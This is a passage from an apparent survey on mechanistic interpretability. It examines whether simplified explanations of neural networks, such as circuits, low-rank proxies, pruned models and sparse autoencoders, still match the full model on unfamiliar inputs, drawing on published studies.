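Later layers often partly cancel what earlier layers write. In five of the seven model families discussed in *Closed Gates Leak* (2026), the average cosine between the contributions of adjacent layers is about −0.2, where −1 means opposite directions and 0 means unrelated ones. The paper also measures how much an MLP's output changes to offset what the previous layer wrote. In the six models with the most cancellation, the MLP offset a randomly chosen contribution from the previous layer 0.95 to 1.01 times as strongly as the one that belonged to the token. A response that depends so little on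 content might well continue on unfamiliar inputs. However, the random contributions came from the layer's usual output, so the experiment did not test unfamiliar ones.

Other components may also compensate when one contribution disappears, as the backup heads did in the indirect object task. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such compensation on ordinary text in several models, but the amount varied between heads. This compensation makes a sudden failure less likely but does not rule one out.

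### Thresholds

A small error can also have a large effect if it changes whether a later component activates. Consider a ReLU neuron that activates when a signal s exceeds 1 and has a strong effect on one logit:

contribution = 200 × max(0, s − 1)

Suppose the explained part of the computation gives s = 0.5 on familiar inputs, and the remainder adds 0.05. The neuron stays off with or without the remainder, so the error has no effect. On an unfamiliar input, the explained part gives 0.98 and the remainder again adds 0.05. The explanation predicts that the neuron contributes zero, but the real signal is 1.03, which turns the neuron on, and it contributes 6.

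A ReLU neuron's output changes slope at the threshold but does not jump, so the effect of an error in its input can never exceed the error multiplied by the weights that follow. Growth by a factor of 200 would be large for a single step, but five successive layers that each triple the error multiply it by 243. Normalization makes such growth harder because the error has to increase relative to everything else in the residual stream.

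At some steps, a tiny change in the input can make the output jump. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many MLPs, called experts. One of the models that Qiu and colleagues trained uses the 8 highest-scoring experts out of 256, so a tiny change in the scores can swap the eighth expert for the ninth. The other seven stay the same, which limits the effect. There is no similar limit when a model always outputs the token with the highest logit. If the top two logits are nearly equal, a tiny error can change the token, and the model then continues from a different text.

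### A network built to compute two different things

A single network can combine these mechanisms, so that an explanation fits it perfectly on one kind of input and does not apply on another. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues built such networks in *Don't trust your eyes* (2024) and proved that the approach is general.

Their subject was feature visualization, a method that shows what a unit in an image classifier responds to by generating a synthetic image that activates it as strongly as possible. They built a unit that responds to feathers in natural images but whose visualization shows a donut. Let F be the response of an ordinary feather unit and D the response of an ordinary donut unit. A detector E outputs 1 for a natural image and 0 for a synthetic one. The new unit computes

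output = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F + kE − k)

where k is at least as large as any value of D or F. Say D = 7, F = 3 and k = 10. On a natural image, the first term is max(0, −3), or 0, and the second is 3, so the output equals F. On a synthetic image, the first term is 7 and the second is max(0, −7), or 0, so the output equals D.

The proof works for any two functions F and D that neural networks compute, as long as their values are bounded and never negative. If the two kinds of input do not overlap, a large enough network can compute a function that separates them, so there is a network that equals F on all natural inputs and D on all the others.

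Geirhos and colleagues wanted to show that synthetic images can mislead people about natural ones, but their construction shows the reverse equally well. An explanation that describes only F matches the network on every natural image. Ablation on natural images would not reveal the omission either. Replacing D with any value from 0 to 10 leaves the output unchanged, and replacing E with its average has no effect because that average is 1. On synthetic images, however, the remainder determines the entire output.

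The idea also works in practice. When the researchers altered every unit in the last layer of Inception-V1, an image classifier, its accuracy on natural images fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because the detector was right 99.49% of the time. In a second network, they added units that stayed at zero on all the training images, which made the visualizations of a whole layer nearly identical without changing the accuracy.

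The researchers designed these networks to behave this way, and the hidden pathway activates only for inputs they chose. They report that their changes did not affect the networks' behavior on other out-of-distribution images. They also studied an unmodified Inception-V1, comparing the activations produced by a visualization of a class with those produced by natural images of that class. In the first two-thirds of the layers, the two were about as dissimilar as activations from natural images of unrelated classes. Very unusual inputs can therefore take a different route through an ordinary network, but this does not show that an explanation of the usual route would predict the wrong output.

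Ordinary training can also leave a network's off-distribution behavior undetermined. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of transformers on simple tasks where more than one rule gives perfect accuracy on familiar inputs. Different networks followed different rules on unfamiliar inputs. The researchers chose tasks that allowed this, so the result is not evidence of how often it happens in large language models.

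A remainder that is negligible in testing can therefore determine the output on other inputs. No average over the tested inputs can rule this out, because two networks that compute the same thing on those inputs get the same score. Ruling it out would require knowing more about the network's structure or about how training selects among the networks that fit the data. However, the argument establishes only that networks whose remainder grows in this way exist, so it does not show that training tends to produce them.

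## Do simplified versions of a model match it on unfamiliar inputs?

Geirhos and colleagues designed their two-path networks to mislead. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024, first released in 2023), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues looked for a similar mismatch in networks that were not designed to mislead. They replaced one part of a trained transformer with a simpler version, called the result a simplified proxy, and measured how often its predictions matched the original's on familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

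### Nested brackets

The main task was to predict the next symbol in a string of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. After "( [ ] {", the next closing bracket has to be "}", because the most recent bracket that is still open must close first. A two-layer transformer can solve this by using its first layer to compute the nesting depth at each position and its second layer to attend to the last bracket opened at the current depth.

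Friedman and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on such strings and tested them on three kinds of new string:

- Seen structure: the pattern of opening and closing brackets occurred in training, but with other bracket types.
- Unseen structure: the pattern is new, but no deeper than ten levels.
- Unseen depth: the nesting goes beyond ten levels.

All the simplifications concerned attention. An attention head computes a vector called a query for the current position and a vector called a key for each position it can look at. The dot product of the query and a key is that position's score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The researchers simplified this calculation in three ways:

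1. They projected the keys and queries onto a few directions, the top singular vectors, which capture as much of these vectors as possible on the training data.
2. They sorted the keys and queries into clusters and replaced each one with the center of its cluster.
3. They gave all the attention to the highest-scoring position, which is called one-hot attention.

With projection, the remainder has a simple formula. If Pq and Pk are the parts of a query and a key that lie along the chosen directions, the score is

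q·k = Pq·Pk + (q − Pq)·(k − Pk)

The proxy keeps the first term and drops the second.

The proxy with only four dimensions agreed with the original model almost 100% of the time in distribution, but the two disagreed markedly on strings with unseen structures. The original still handled those strings, so the directions the researchers discarded contributed to its ability to generalize.

One-hot attention, by contrast, matched the original everywhere except on unseen depths, where it was more accurate. Softmax attention can become diluted as the number of positions grows. If the right bracket's score is 3 higher than every other score, its weight is e³ / (e³ + 10), or 67%, with 10 other positions, but only 33% with 40. One-hot attention gives it 100% in both cases, so it can succeed on a deep string where the original fails.

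A simplified version that outperforms the model still predicts its behavior incorrectly. Anyone who relied on the one-hot version would have expected the network to handle deeper nesting than it could. The unexplained remainder improved the network's performance in the projection experiment but caused mistakes in the one-hot experiment, so it isn't safe to assume that a simplified version will underestimate the model's abilities.

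### Code and simple commands

Friedman and colleagues also studied a model trained to complete Java code. One of its attention heads helps it copy words that appeared earlier, such as the name of a variable. When they simplified only that head, the model agreed with the original on 75% of repeated words in Java and on as few as 61% in other programming languages.

Disagreement rose from 25% on Java to as much as 39%. More than half of the disagreement was therefore already present on Java, where scoring repeated words separately would have revealed it.

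The researchers found no gap on some unfamiliar inputs, such as Java code with deeper nesting than the training examples. They also used SCAN, a dataset of commands such as "jump twice" that a model translates into sequences of actions. There was no gap when "jump" appeared in new combinations, and only a small one when the sequences were longer than in training. The models were small, and the researchers simplified one part at a time, so the results don't show what would happen if someone simplified a whole network, where the errors might accumulate or partly cancel.

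### Weak features or narrow data

Friedman and colleagues suggest that some features account for little of the variation in a network's activations but matter more on unfamiliar inputs. A method that keeps the directions with the most variation would discard these features first.

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) shows the first half of this explanation in a small network that had learned one easy feature and one hard one. Keeping the two directions with the most variance preserved the easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until the researchers kept at least four directions. If the familiar data had required only the easy feature, two directions would have seemed to explain the network completely. A follow-up, *Representation biases* (2025), adds that features like the hard one may be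 difficult to detect unless researchers already know what to look for.

A direction's variance is a poor guide to its importance in larger models too. In *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026), researchers nudged the internal states of language models by 5% of their usual size and measured how far the predictions moved. Nudges along the eight directions with the most variance moved predictions by 0.12 nats, about a fifth as much as random nudges, while nudges along the eight most sensitive directions moved them by 6 nats. Every model in the study, up to one with seven billion parameters, needed 70–90% of its dimensions to stay within 5% of its normal behavior. These measurements come from ordinary text, so they show that low-variance directions matter, but not that those directions matter more off-distribution.

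The rival explanation is that the simplification was fitted on too narrow a range of data. Friedman and colleagues computed their singular vectors from the training strings. With a wider range of strings, the same method might have chosen better directions without using more of them.

A simplification may stop matching the full model on unfamiliar inputs because it was fitted to data that was too narrow or because it has too few dimensions. Refitting it on the unfamiliar inputs with the same number of dimensions can help separate these explanations. If it then matches the model, the original data was too narrow. If it matches only with more dimensions, the model's behavior on those inputs depends on features that a simplification of the original size cannot hold. Both explanations can be partly right, because a direction that barely varies on the old data may vary a lot on the new data.

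### Refitting in larger models

Engineers run a similar test when they compress language models to save memory. In low-rank compression, they write each weight matrix as a sum of components and use a sample of text, called calibration data, to identify the least important ones, which they drop. This resembles Friedman and colleagues' projection but covers many parts of a much larger model at once.

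*FLRC* (2025) reports results for two such methods on Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with about three billion parameters. The researchers calibrated each method on either WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, or C4, a collection of web pages. The table shows how much 10% compression increased the loss, in nats, converted from their results.

| Method | Calibration data | Added loss on WikiText-2 | Added loss on C4 |
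|---|---|---|---|
| SVD-LLM | WikiText-2 | 0.63 | 1.44 |
| SVD-LLM | C4 | 1.58 | 0.96 |
| FLRC | WikiText-2 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| FLRC | C4 | 0.89 | 0.49 |

The loss added by SVD-LLM compression grew by 0.81 nats when the test text changed from Wikipedia to web pages. Recalibrating on web pages removed 0.48 nats of that increase, or about 60%. The rest may reflect that web pages are more varied and need more components. When the change was from web pages to Wikipedia, recalibrating on Wikipedia removed the whole increase. Unsuitable calibration data therefore explains most of the increase in this case, although a large error remains even with suitable data.

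Zhu, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Different Prompts, Different Ranks*, found that the largest components of LLaMA-7B were important on every dataset, but the importance of the smaller ones depended heavily on the dataset. The components that mattered for mathematics problems were more scattered than, and different from, those that mattered for Wikipedia articles. Even among Wikipedia passages, compression caused a few sharp spikes in error that did not occur in the full model.

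Zhu and colleagues then trained a small router to choose which components to keep for each prompt. This raised average accuracy by up to 10% over compression methods that keep the same components for every prompt. Wider calibration data would therefore not solve the whole problem, because a fixed set of a given size cannot include all the components that different prompts need.

Some simplifications are less sensitive to the choice of data. *RACE* (Tenison, Alabdulkareem and colleagues, 2026) shortened the queries and keys in models with three to seven billion parameters, keeping the coordinates with the largest values on a calibration sample. Changing the sample altered results by less than 6% on most tasks. But the method typically kept half or more of the coordinates, so it discarded much less than a four-dimensional proxy does.

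Refitting has also had mixed results for dictionaries of features. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* adjusted the directions of a sparse autoencoder's features to suit prompts designed to provoke hallucinations, using only about 2,000 activations from those prompts and leaving the strength of each feature's activation unchanged. The adjustment removed 96% of the change in loss that reconstruction caused in GPT-2 small, 35% in Pythia-1.4B and 8% in Llama-3.1-8B. These figures include any error the autoencoders also make on familiar text, so they do not isolate the effect of the unfamiliar prompts. The smaller benefit in Llama might also come from the method, which aligned only 64 directions there.

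More data from the new setting does not always improve the fit. When the same researchers trained a transcoder for GPT-2 small from scratch on the unfamiliar data, the change in loss rose from 0.047 to 0.276 nats.

### Different simplifications of one model

 

In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) trained BERT, a 2018 language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They then removed half of its components (attention heads and MLP layers combined), choosing them so that the predictions changed as little as possible. The procedure could remove MLP layers but removed only attention heads. Repeating the procedure with 12 random seeds gave 12 different simplified models, all within 3 percentage points of the full model's accuracy on familiar sentences.

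The unfamiliar test used pairs of sentences that share many words, but where the second does not follow from the first. For example, "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not imply "The actor ran". On pairs of this form, the full model was right 33% of the time, while the simplified models ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%. Again, some simplified models did worse than the full model and others did better, but this time one method had produced them all from the same model.

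When Bhaskar and colleagues removed 70% of the components, accuracy on familiar sentences fell from 83% to 74–76%, but the model lost almost all ability to handle the misleading pairs. The same nine attention heads remained in every simplified model, and several of them attend to words that the two sentences share. In the full model, additional heads build on the output of those nine to correct this shortcut. Pruning removed the correcting heads because the shortcut is enough for most familiar sentences. The researchers found similar results in RoBERTa and GPT-2, but caution that models with seven billion or more parameters may generalize differently.

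*UniComp* (2026) reports that larger models, when pruned or distilled, keep most of their scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions but get much worse at reasoning, following instructions and working in several languages. These tests measure ability rather than agreement with the original model, so they don't show how often the compressed and original models give different wrong answers.

### From a proxy to a rule

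A simplified proxy and the explanation drawn from it may generalize differently. A researcher who saw that four dimensions track nesting depth would probably write a rule about depth, and that rule might hold on strings where the four-dimensional proxy fails.

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) tested rule-based explanations of small transformers. They translated the transformers into programs, removed every step that made little difference, and replaced learned operations with simple ones where they could. They counted a program as faithful if, on at least 90% of the test inputs, all its predictions matched the model's.

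One of their programs describes a model that handles a single type of bracket, nested up to four levels. It computes what share of the symbols so far are opening brackets, closing brackets and the marker that begins the string. Since the marker occurs exactly once, its share provides a unit for counting. The program allows another opening bracket if

share of opening − share of closing < 4 × share of the marker

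The rule allows a closing bracket if there are more opening brackets than closing ones, and allows the string to end if the two are equal in number. It works for strings of any length.

Huang and colleagues trained the models on inputs shorter than 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. Models generalized to the longer inputs on eight algorithmic tasks and 14 formal languages, such as bracket strings. The researchers found faithful programs for all eight tasks and 9 of the languages. When a model failed to generalize, they found no short program that matched it. These results show that a short rule can describe a small model well beyond its training lengths. But because the researchers also used inputs of up to 150 symbols to find the programs, the results don't show that a rule found on short inputs would have predicted the model's behavior on long ones.

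## Where do published circuits stop matching the full model?

The indirect object circuit makes up only 1.1% of GPT-2 small's attention heads, counting each head separately at each position in the sentence, but it recovers 87% of the full model's preference for the right name. Wang and colleagues caution that a circuit with a high score can still be incomplete. They give the example of a hypothetical network that runs two identical circuits side by side and succeeds if either one works. Each circuit alone would score 100%, so a researcher who found one would have no reason to look for the other.

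They therefore added a test of completeness, which removes the same set of heads K from the circuit C and from the full model M:

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

F is the average logit difference between the two names. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, both values should change by about the same amount for any K.

The backup heads show why this test is needed. A smaller circuit without them, and without certain heads that lower the right name's score, came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference of 3.56, while the full circuit was 0.46 below the model. But when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads, or all heads of one type, the smaller circuit lost much more of its performance than the model did. The smaller circuit was therefore less complete than the full one, even though it matched the model's logit difference more closely.

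Before the researchers removed the Name Movers, four of the eight backup heads already behaved much like them, two copied both names equally, and two tended to copy the subject. Wang and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 developed this redundancy because of dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network.

The full circuit passed the tests with random sets of heads and with whole types of head. But a search that picked heads one at a time to maximize the mismatch found sets with an incompleteness of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed several types of head, and the researchers could not explain them.

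A circuit can also stop matching the full model when the input changes, even if no components are removed from either. The circuit may omit components or connections that matter for the new input. The ablation used to remove the rest of the network may distort the result. Or the researchers may have defined the task too narrowly to cover the new input, which the model handles by a different mechanism.

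### The worst cases on familiar tasks

To find the inputs on which circuits match the full model worst, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, tested three published ones:

- the indirect object circuit
- a "greater-than" circuit in GPT-2 small, which completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1741 to 17" with a later year
- a "docstring" circuit in a four-layer model without MLPs, which names the next parameter in the description of a Python function

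They replaced the activations flowing through every connection outside the circuit with those from a second input. Then they compared the circuit's predictions with the model's using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL divergence = Σ M(t) × ln[M(t) / C(t)]

M(t) and C(t) are the probabilities that the model and the circuit give to token t. The divergence is zero if these probabilities are equal for every token. If the model gives one token a probability of 100%, a divergence of 1 nat means the circuit gives that token 37%, and a divergence of 5 nats means it gives 0.7%.

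For each task, the researchers paired each of 1,000 inputs with each of 1,000 replacement inputs, making a million pairs. This was a harsher test than the circuits were built for. In the original indirect object test, the replacement sentence had different names but the same place and object, while here the place and object could change too. The researchers also ran a milder test with matched replacements, again on a million pairs. The table gives the KL divergence in nats.

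| Circuit | Replacement input | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Any | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Indirect object | Matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | Any | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Docstring | Matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | Any | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Greater-than | Matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The researchers defend the harsher test on the grounds that places and objects play no part in the published explanation of the indirect object circuit, so changing them should make no difference. But keeping them the same in the replacements reduces the average divergence by almost 90%, so most of the divergence depends on the choice of ablation.

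The extreme figures from the harsher test should also be read with caution. In two of its ten worst indirect object pairs, the circuit's most likely token is still the right name, which the full model also strongly favors. The most likely of about 50,000 tokens must have a probability of at least one in 50,000, so the circuit's loss on that name is at most 10.8 nats. With these predictions, the reported divergences above 13 are practically impossible, so either the divergences or the listed predictions seem to contain an error.

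The matched test has no such inconsistency, but it still shows clear failures. Its highest divergence is 15 standard deviations above the mean. In all ten of the worst cases listed, the model predicted the right name and the circuit repeated the subject's name. For example, when Jacob is out with Stephen and gives someone a necklace, the model predicted "Stephen" and the circuit predicted "Jacob".

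Eight of these ten sentences involve a kiss, a necklace or a ring, though the dataset has eight objects. The researchers hypothesize that parts of the model outside the circuit are dormant in ordinary contexts but activate around romantic objects. A breakdown by object supports the pattern for kisses and necklaces, but other objects also caused large failures, and the worst pair in the harsher test involved a basketball. All ten of the matched sentences also say that the two people "had a lot of fun", so the wording may matter as much as the object. Nobody identified the components responsible for the failures.

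In the harsher test of the docstring circuit, seven of the ten worst pairs used the same replacement function, which had a parameter called "file". The circuit predicted "file" in all seven, although the function it was supposed to describe had no such parameter. The word could have reached the output only through connections outside the circuit, so those connections can carry parameter names. With matched replacements, the circuit usually predicted a parameter of the right function, but one that the description had already covered.

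The greater-than circuit matched the full model most closely. Even on its ten worst pairs from the harsher test, its most likely answer was the same as the model's. The largest divergences occurred when the original year was late in the century and the replacement year was early. For example, only the endings 95 to 99 are valid after 1694, while 02 to 99 are valid after 1601. If the model spread its probability evenly over the first 5 endings and the circuit spread its probability evenly over all 98, the divergence would be ln(98/5), or about 3 nats. That would account for a bit more than half of the maximum divergence.

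### How many samples a worst-case claim needs

No sample can reveal the true maximum, but it can provide a limit that holds for, say, 99% of inputs. In the method that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso propose, a researcher draws n independent samples, sorts their divergences from low to high, and reads off a value slightly above the percentile of interest. For the p-th percentile, with a safety margin ε, this is the value at position k = (p + ε)n, rounded up. The chance that it is at least as high as the true percentile is

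P(Y ≤ k − 1), where Y follows a binomial distribution with n trials and success probability p

The formula counts how many samples fall below the true percentile. The limit is too low only if k or more of them do.

The method needs 1,049 samples for 95% confidence about the 99th percentile, with a margin of 0.5 percentage points. The limit is then the sixth-highest divergence among those samples. The method needs 31,236 samples for 99.9% confidence about the 99.9th percentile, with a margin of 0.05 percentage points.

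The million pairs in the harsher test reused the same 1,000 inputs and 1,000 replacements, so they were not independent. Treating them as 1,000 independent samples gives about 93% confidence for the 99th percentile. For the indirect object task, the limit also applies only to the eight objects in the dataset.

### When the ablation gives the answer away

The indirect object circuit should fail on sentences that repeat both names, but Wang and colleagues tested only the full model on them. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested both the circuit and the full model in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They added one or two short sentences about Mary before the sentence in which John gives someone a drink. The table shows the logit difference in favor of "Mary".

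| Mentions of Mary | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with restored connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | not needed |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The circuit did not fail. It outperformed the model, with faithfulness scores of 129% and 259%.

The mismatch comes from the ablation. The circuit connects its heads for detecting repeated names only to the second "John", because nothing else was repeated in the original sentences. When researchers test the circuit, they ablate every other path into those heads, so the heads cannot detect that "Mary" is repeated too. The circuit therefore always suppresses "John", which happens to be right. One S-Inhibition head attends about equally to the repeated "Mary" and the repeated "John" in the full model, but more than twice as much to "John" in the circuit.

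Nainani and colleagues attribute the circuit's success to the knockout procedure, but the procedure has this effect only because the circuit omits connections that the model uses. When they restored ten connections from the second "Mary", the circuit's logit difference fell to 77% of the model's. For sentences with three mentions of Mary, restoring 20 connections brought it to 79%. Neither change required adding heads.

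The omitted connections are an example of a remainder that matters only on unfamiliar inputs. They had little effect on the original sentences, but on the altered ones they carry a signal that makes the model less likely to choose the right name. The corrected circuit still misses more than a fifth of the model's logit difference, compared with about a tenth for the original circuit on the original sentences.

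Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven studies and found that no two used the same ablation method. Some ablate a component's whole output, while others ablate only its connection to one later component. The studies also use different replacement values and ablate at different tokens.

The direction of the test also affects a circuit's faithfulness score. One approach runs the model on the original sentence and replaces all activations outside the circuit with those from an altered sentence. Another runs the model on the altered sentence and inserts the original activations into the circuit. In the second approach, information from the original sentence can pass from the circuit through components outside it, so the test counts their contribution as the circuit's. Miller and colleagues conclude that faithfulness scores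 reflect researchers' choices of method as well as the circuit.

### Extreme scores from small denominators

Some apparent failures result from the scoring formula. Faithfulness is the circuit's response to a change of input divided by the model's response, so the score can be very large when the model's response is tiny. Suppose changing the subject from singular to plural shifts the model's preference between singular and plural verbs by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21. The circuit's faithfulness is then 2,100%, although the two responses differ by only 0.2.

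Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found this pattern in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. They measured unfaithfulness, the distance of the score from 1. For one sentence, a circuit with 31 connections had an unfaithfulness of 0.27, but this rose to about 80 when they allowed more connections. The worst scores tended to occur on sentences where the model's own response was close to zero. The undivided gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those sentences, so Wu and colleagues consider the variation between individual sentences largely harmless.

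Their argument does not explain the failures on kisses and necklaces, because KL divergence is not divided by the size of the model's response. It also does not explain the 259% score on sentences with three mentions of Mary, where the gap was almost 2 logits before division.

### One task, several circuits

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested the assumption that a model handles all examples of a task in the same way. They used 32 variants of four tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The variants differed in complexity (two people or three), syntax (active or passive) or domain (names or single letters).

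The researchers found a separate circuit for each variant, each keeping 5% of the model's connections. They then ran each circuit on a related variant and compared its faithfulness with that of the variant's own circuit. They counted a shortfall as a failure if it was larger than the sampling noise.

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
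| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In the entity binding task, which supplies about three quarters of the pairs, the model has to recall which object is in which box. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object listed had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The model relies on different connections depending on the object's position in the list, even though the task seems to be the same.

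Transfer in only one direction may mean that one circuit contains most of the other. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, a circuit for adding three numbers also handled sums of two, but a circuit for adding two did not handle sums of three. The circuit for the simpler variant then omits components that the harder variant needs. The seven pairs where neither circuit transfers are stronger evidence that the model uses different mechanisms for the two variants. The counts do not show how large each failure is, because any shortfall above the noise counts as a failure.

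A circuit found on more varied data can cover more cases, but it can also hide the model's use of several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues deliberately mixed data from two tasks, addition and entity binding. The resulting circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. The circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the one found on entity binding alone scored 0.12 on addition. About 98% of the mixed circuit's connections also appeared in at least one of the two separate circuits, so its high scores did not mean that the model had a single mechanism for both tasks.

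The proposed remedy is to group examples by which connections matter most for each, then find one circuit per group. In the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, this method put the two variants mostly into separate groups. In four of those seven, the new circuits also clearly specialized in different variants. For the other 129 pairs, the results were not consistently more structured than those from random groups.

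Wu and colleagues found an even sharper split in how GPT-2 small makes verbs agree with their subjects. Their sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but had almost no connections in common between groups. In one case, they used a circuit found on one sentence to encourage plural verbs in another, but the model became more likely to use a singular one. They argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because there is no limit to the number of possible templates.

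They also studied models trained to have few nonzero weights. Other researchers had found that such models have smaller circuits. As the number of nonzero weights fell, circuits for different templates overlapped more. But circuits for different tasks also overlapped more, by a comparable amount for one of the tasks, so the result is not clear evidence that the model had merged its mechanisms for a single task.

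These findings seem to conflict with those of Nainani and colleagues, who found that GPT-2 small used the same 26 heads on altered sentences. Part of the difference is that the studies compare different things, since two circuits can contain the same heads but connect them differently. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) also compared the signals that heads receive. For each head, they split the output of earlier components into directions and removed the most influential ones until the head stopped attending to a given token. The removed directions are the signals that caused the head to attend there.

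In GPT-2 small, the indirect object circuits formed clusters that depended strongly on the order of the names. In Pythia-160M, the clusters depended more on small changes of wording. Franco and colleagues gave the same task in four languages and found that components were reused, but the signals were often specific to a language. So on a new kind of sentence, a diagram of heads may still be accurate while the description of what they respond to is wrong.

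### Stable circuits that disagree with the model

If a circuit depends on which examples researchers happen to choose, one response is to keep only the parts that appear consistently. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, developed a way to do this with a mathematical guarantee:

1. Delete each example from the dataset at random, with a fixed probability p.
2. Find a circuit using the examples that remain.
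3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component appears.
4. Keep a component if the counts establish that it appears with a probability above a threshold τ, such as 95%.

With 99.9% confidence, the decision to include a component would then stay the same if someone added, removed or replaced up to r examples, where

r = ln(1.5 − τ) / ln p, rounded down

An experiment on an image classifier used p = 0.6 and a threshold of τ = 0.95, which protects against a single change. One test on GPT-2 small used p = 0.99 with the same threshold, which protects against 59 changes. But that dataset had only 100 prompts, so each circuit was computed from one prompt on average.

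The guarantee covers changes to the examples used to find the circuit, but not the circuit's behavior on new inputs, which Anani and colleagues tested separately. On longer indirect object sentences with distracting details, certified circuits reached 100% accuracy, compared with 99% for ordinary circuits and 98% for the full model. But to reach their best accuracy, they needed 49% of the model's connections, compared with 13% on the original sentences. Many connections that seemed unnecessary for the original sentences may therefore matter for more complicated ones.

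These scores measure how often a circuit gives the correct answer, not how often it agrees with the model. The circuits and the model differ most on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because they mislead image classifiers. The full model identified 7% of them correctly, while the certified circuits identified 94%. Each circuit was built for one class, such as crocodiles, and tested only on images of that class, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100%. On at least 87% of the photographs, averaged over classes, the circuit was right and the model was wrong. The circuits would therefore have predicted the model's answers incorrectly most of the time.

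## What does the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder contain?

Researchers can find the connections missing from a circuit and put them back, as Nainani and colleagues did for the indirect object task. The reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder is harder to study because it is a single unlabeled vector at each token. That vector combines features the autoencoder never learned with its mistakes about features it did learn. How the error changes as autoencoders grow is a clue to how much each contributes.

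### Why larger autoencoders still leave an error

A larger dictionary has room for more features, so the error should shrink. Gao and colleagues measured how fast it shrinks on GPT-4's activations. When they trained each autoencoder as well as a given amount of compute allowed, the fraction of variance unexplained followed

FVU = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084)

where C is the autoencoder's training compute as a fraction of GPT-4's. The second term falls very slowly, and halving it takes about 3,800 times as much compute. If the formula held that far, an autoencoder that took as much compute to train as GPT-4 itself would still leave 14.6% of the variance unexplained. The constant, 0.09, is a floor that no amount of compute removes.

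The floor also depends on how many features can be active at once. Gao and colleagues fitted another formula to autoencoders trained until they stopped improving. Its constant term is about 20% with 32 active features per token and 16% with 512.

The researchers had not expected the error to have a floor, because a large enough autoencoder could have a separate feature for every possible activation and reconstruct them all perfectly. However, those features would not explain the activations.

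Gao and colleagues hypothesize that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, from clear features to something like random noise. To see how noise would behave, they trained autoencoders on random vectors with 768 entries, the same number as in GPT-2 small's activations. Using ten times as many features reduced the error by about 9% on the random vectors and 45% on the real activations. Noise in the activations could therefore make the error appear to reach a floor at any practical autoencoder size, even if it were still shrinking slowly. They say they do not fully understand the floor.

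An autoencoder can also need many dictionary entries to learn some real features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) models an autoencoder as having a fixed number of dictionary entries to divide among the network's features. If each feature is a single direction that is either on or off, the best use of N entries is to learn the N most common features. Each further entry then covers a rarer feature and reduces the average error by less.

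The outlook is worse if some features are feature manifolds, which are shapes that span more than one dimension. A network might place the days of the week around a circle, for example. An autoencoder can approximate a circle with a few entries and keep improving the fit by adding dozens more. In one simulation with a single common manifold, an autoencoder with 100 million entries found only 3 million features, because the manifold took up nearly all the entries. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether this happens in practice. When the points on their toy manifolds also varied in distance from the center, extra entries soon stopped improving the fit, so such manifolds should not take up entries that could represent other features.

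### Linear and nonlinear error

Engels and colleagues looked for patterns in the error. They used published autoencoders for three language models (Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B) and collected about 247,000 activations from ordinary text. They fitted their predictions to 150,000 of these and tested them on the rest.

A weighted sum of the activation's entries explained 70–95% of the variance in the error's squared length in most layers, but less in the first and last few. Simpler predictors, such as the length of the activation or the number of active features, generally did much worse.

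Missing features would explain this result. Suppose the autoencoder lacks two features at right angles, with strengths of 3 and 4 whenever they are active. The squared length of the error is 9 if only the weaker one is active, 16 if only the stronger one is, and 25 if both are. A weighted sum of the activation's components along the two features gives exactly these values if the weights are 3 for the weaker feature and 4 for the stronger one.

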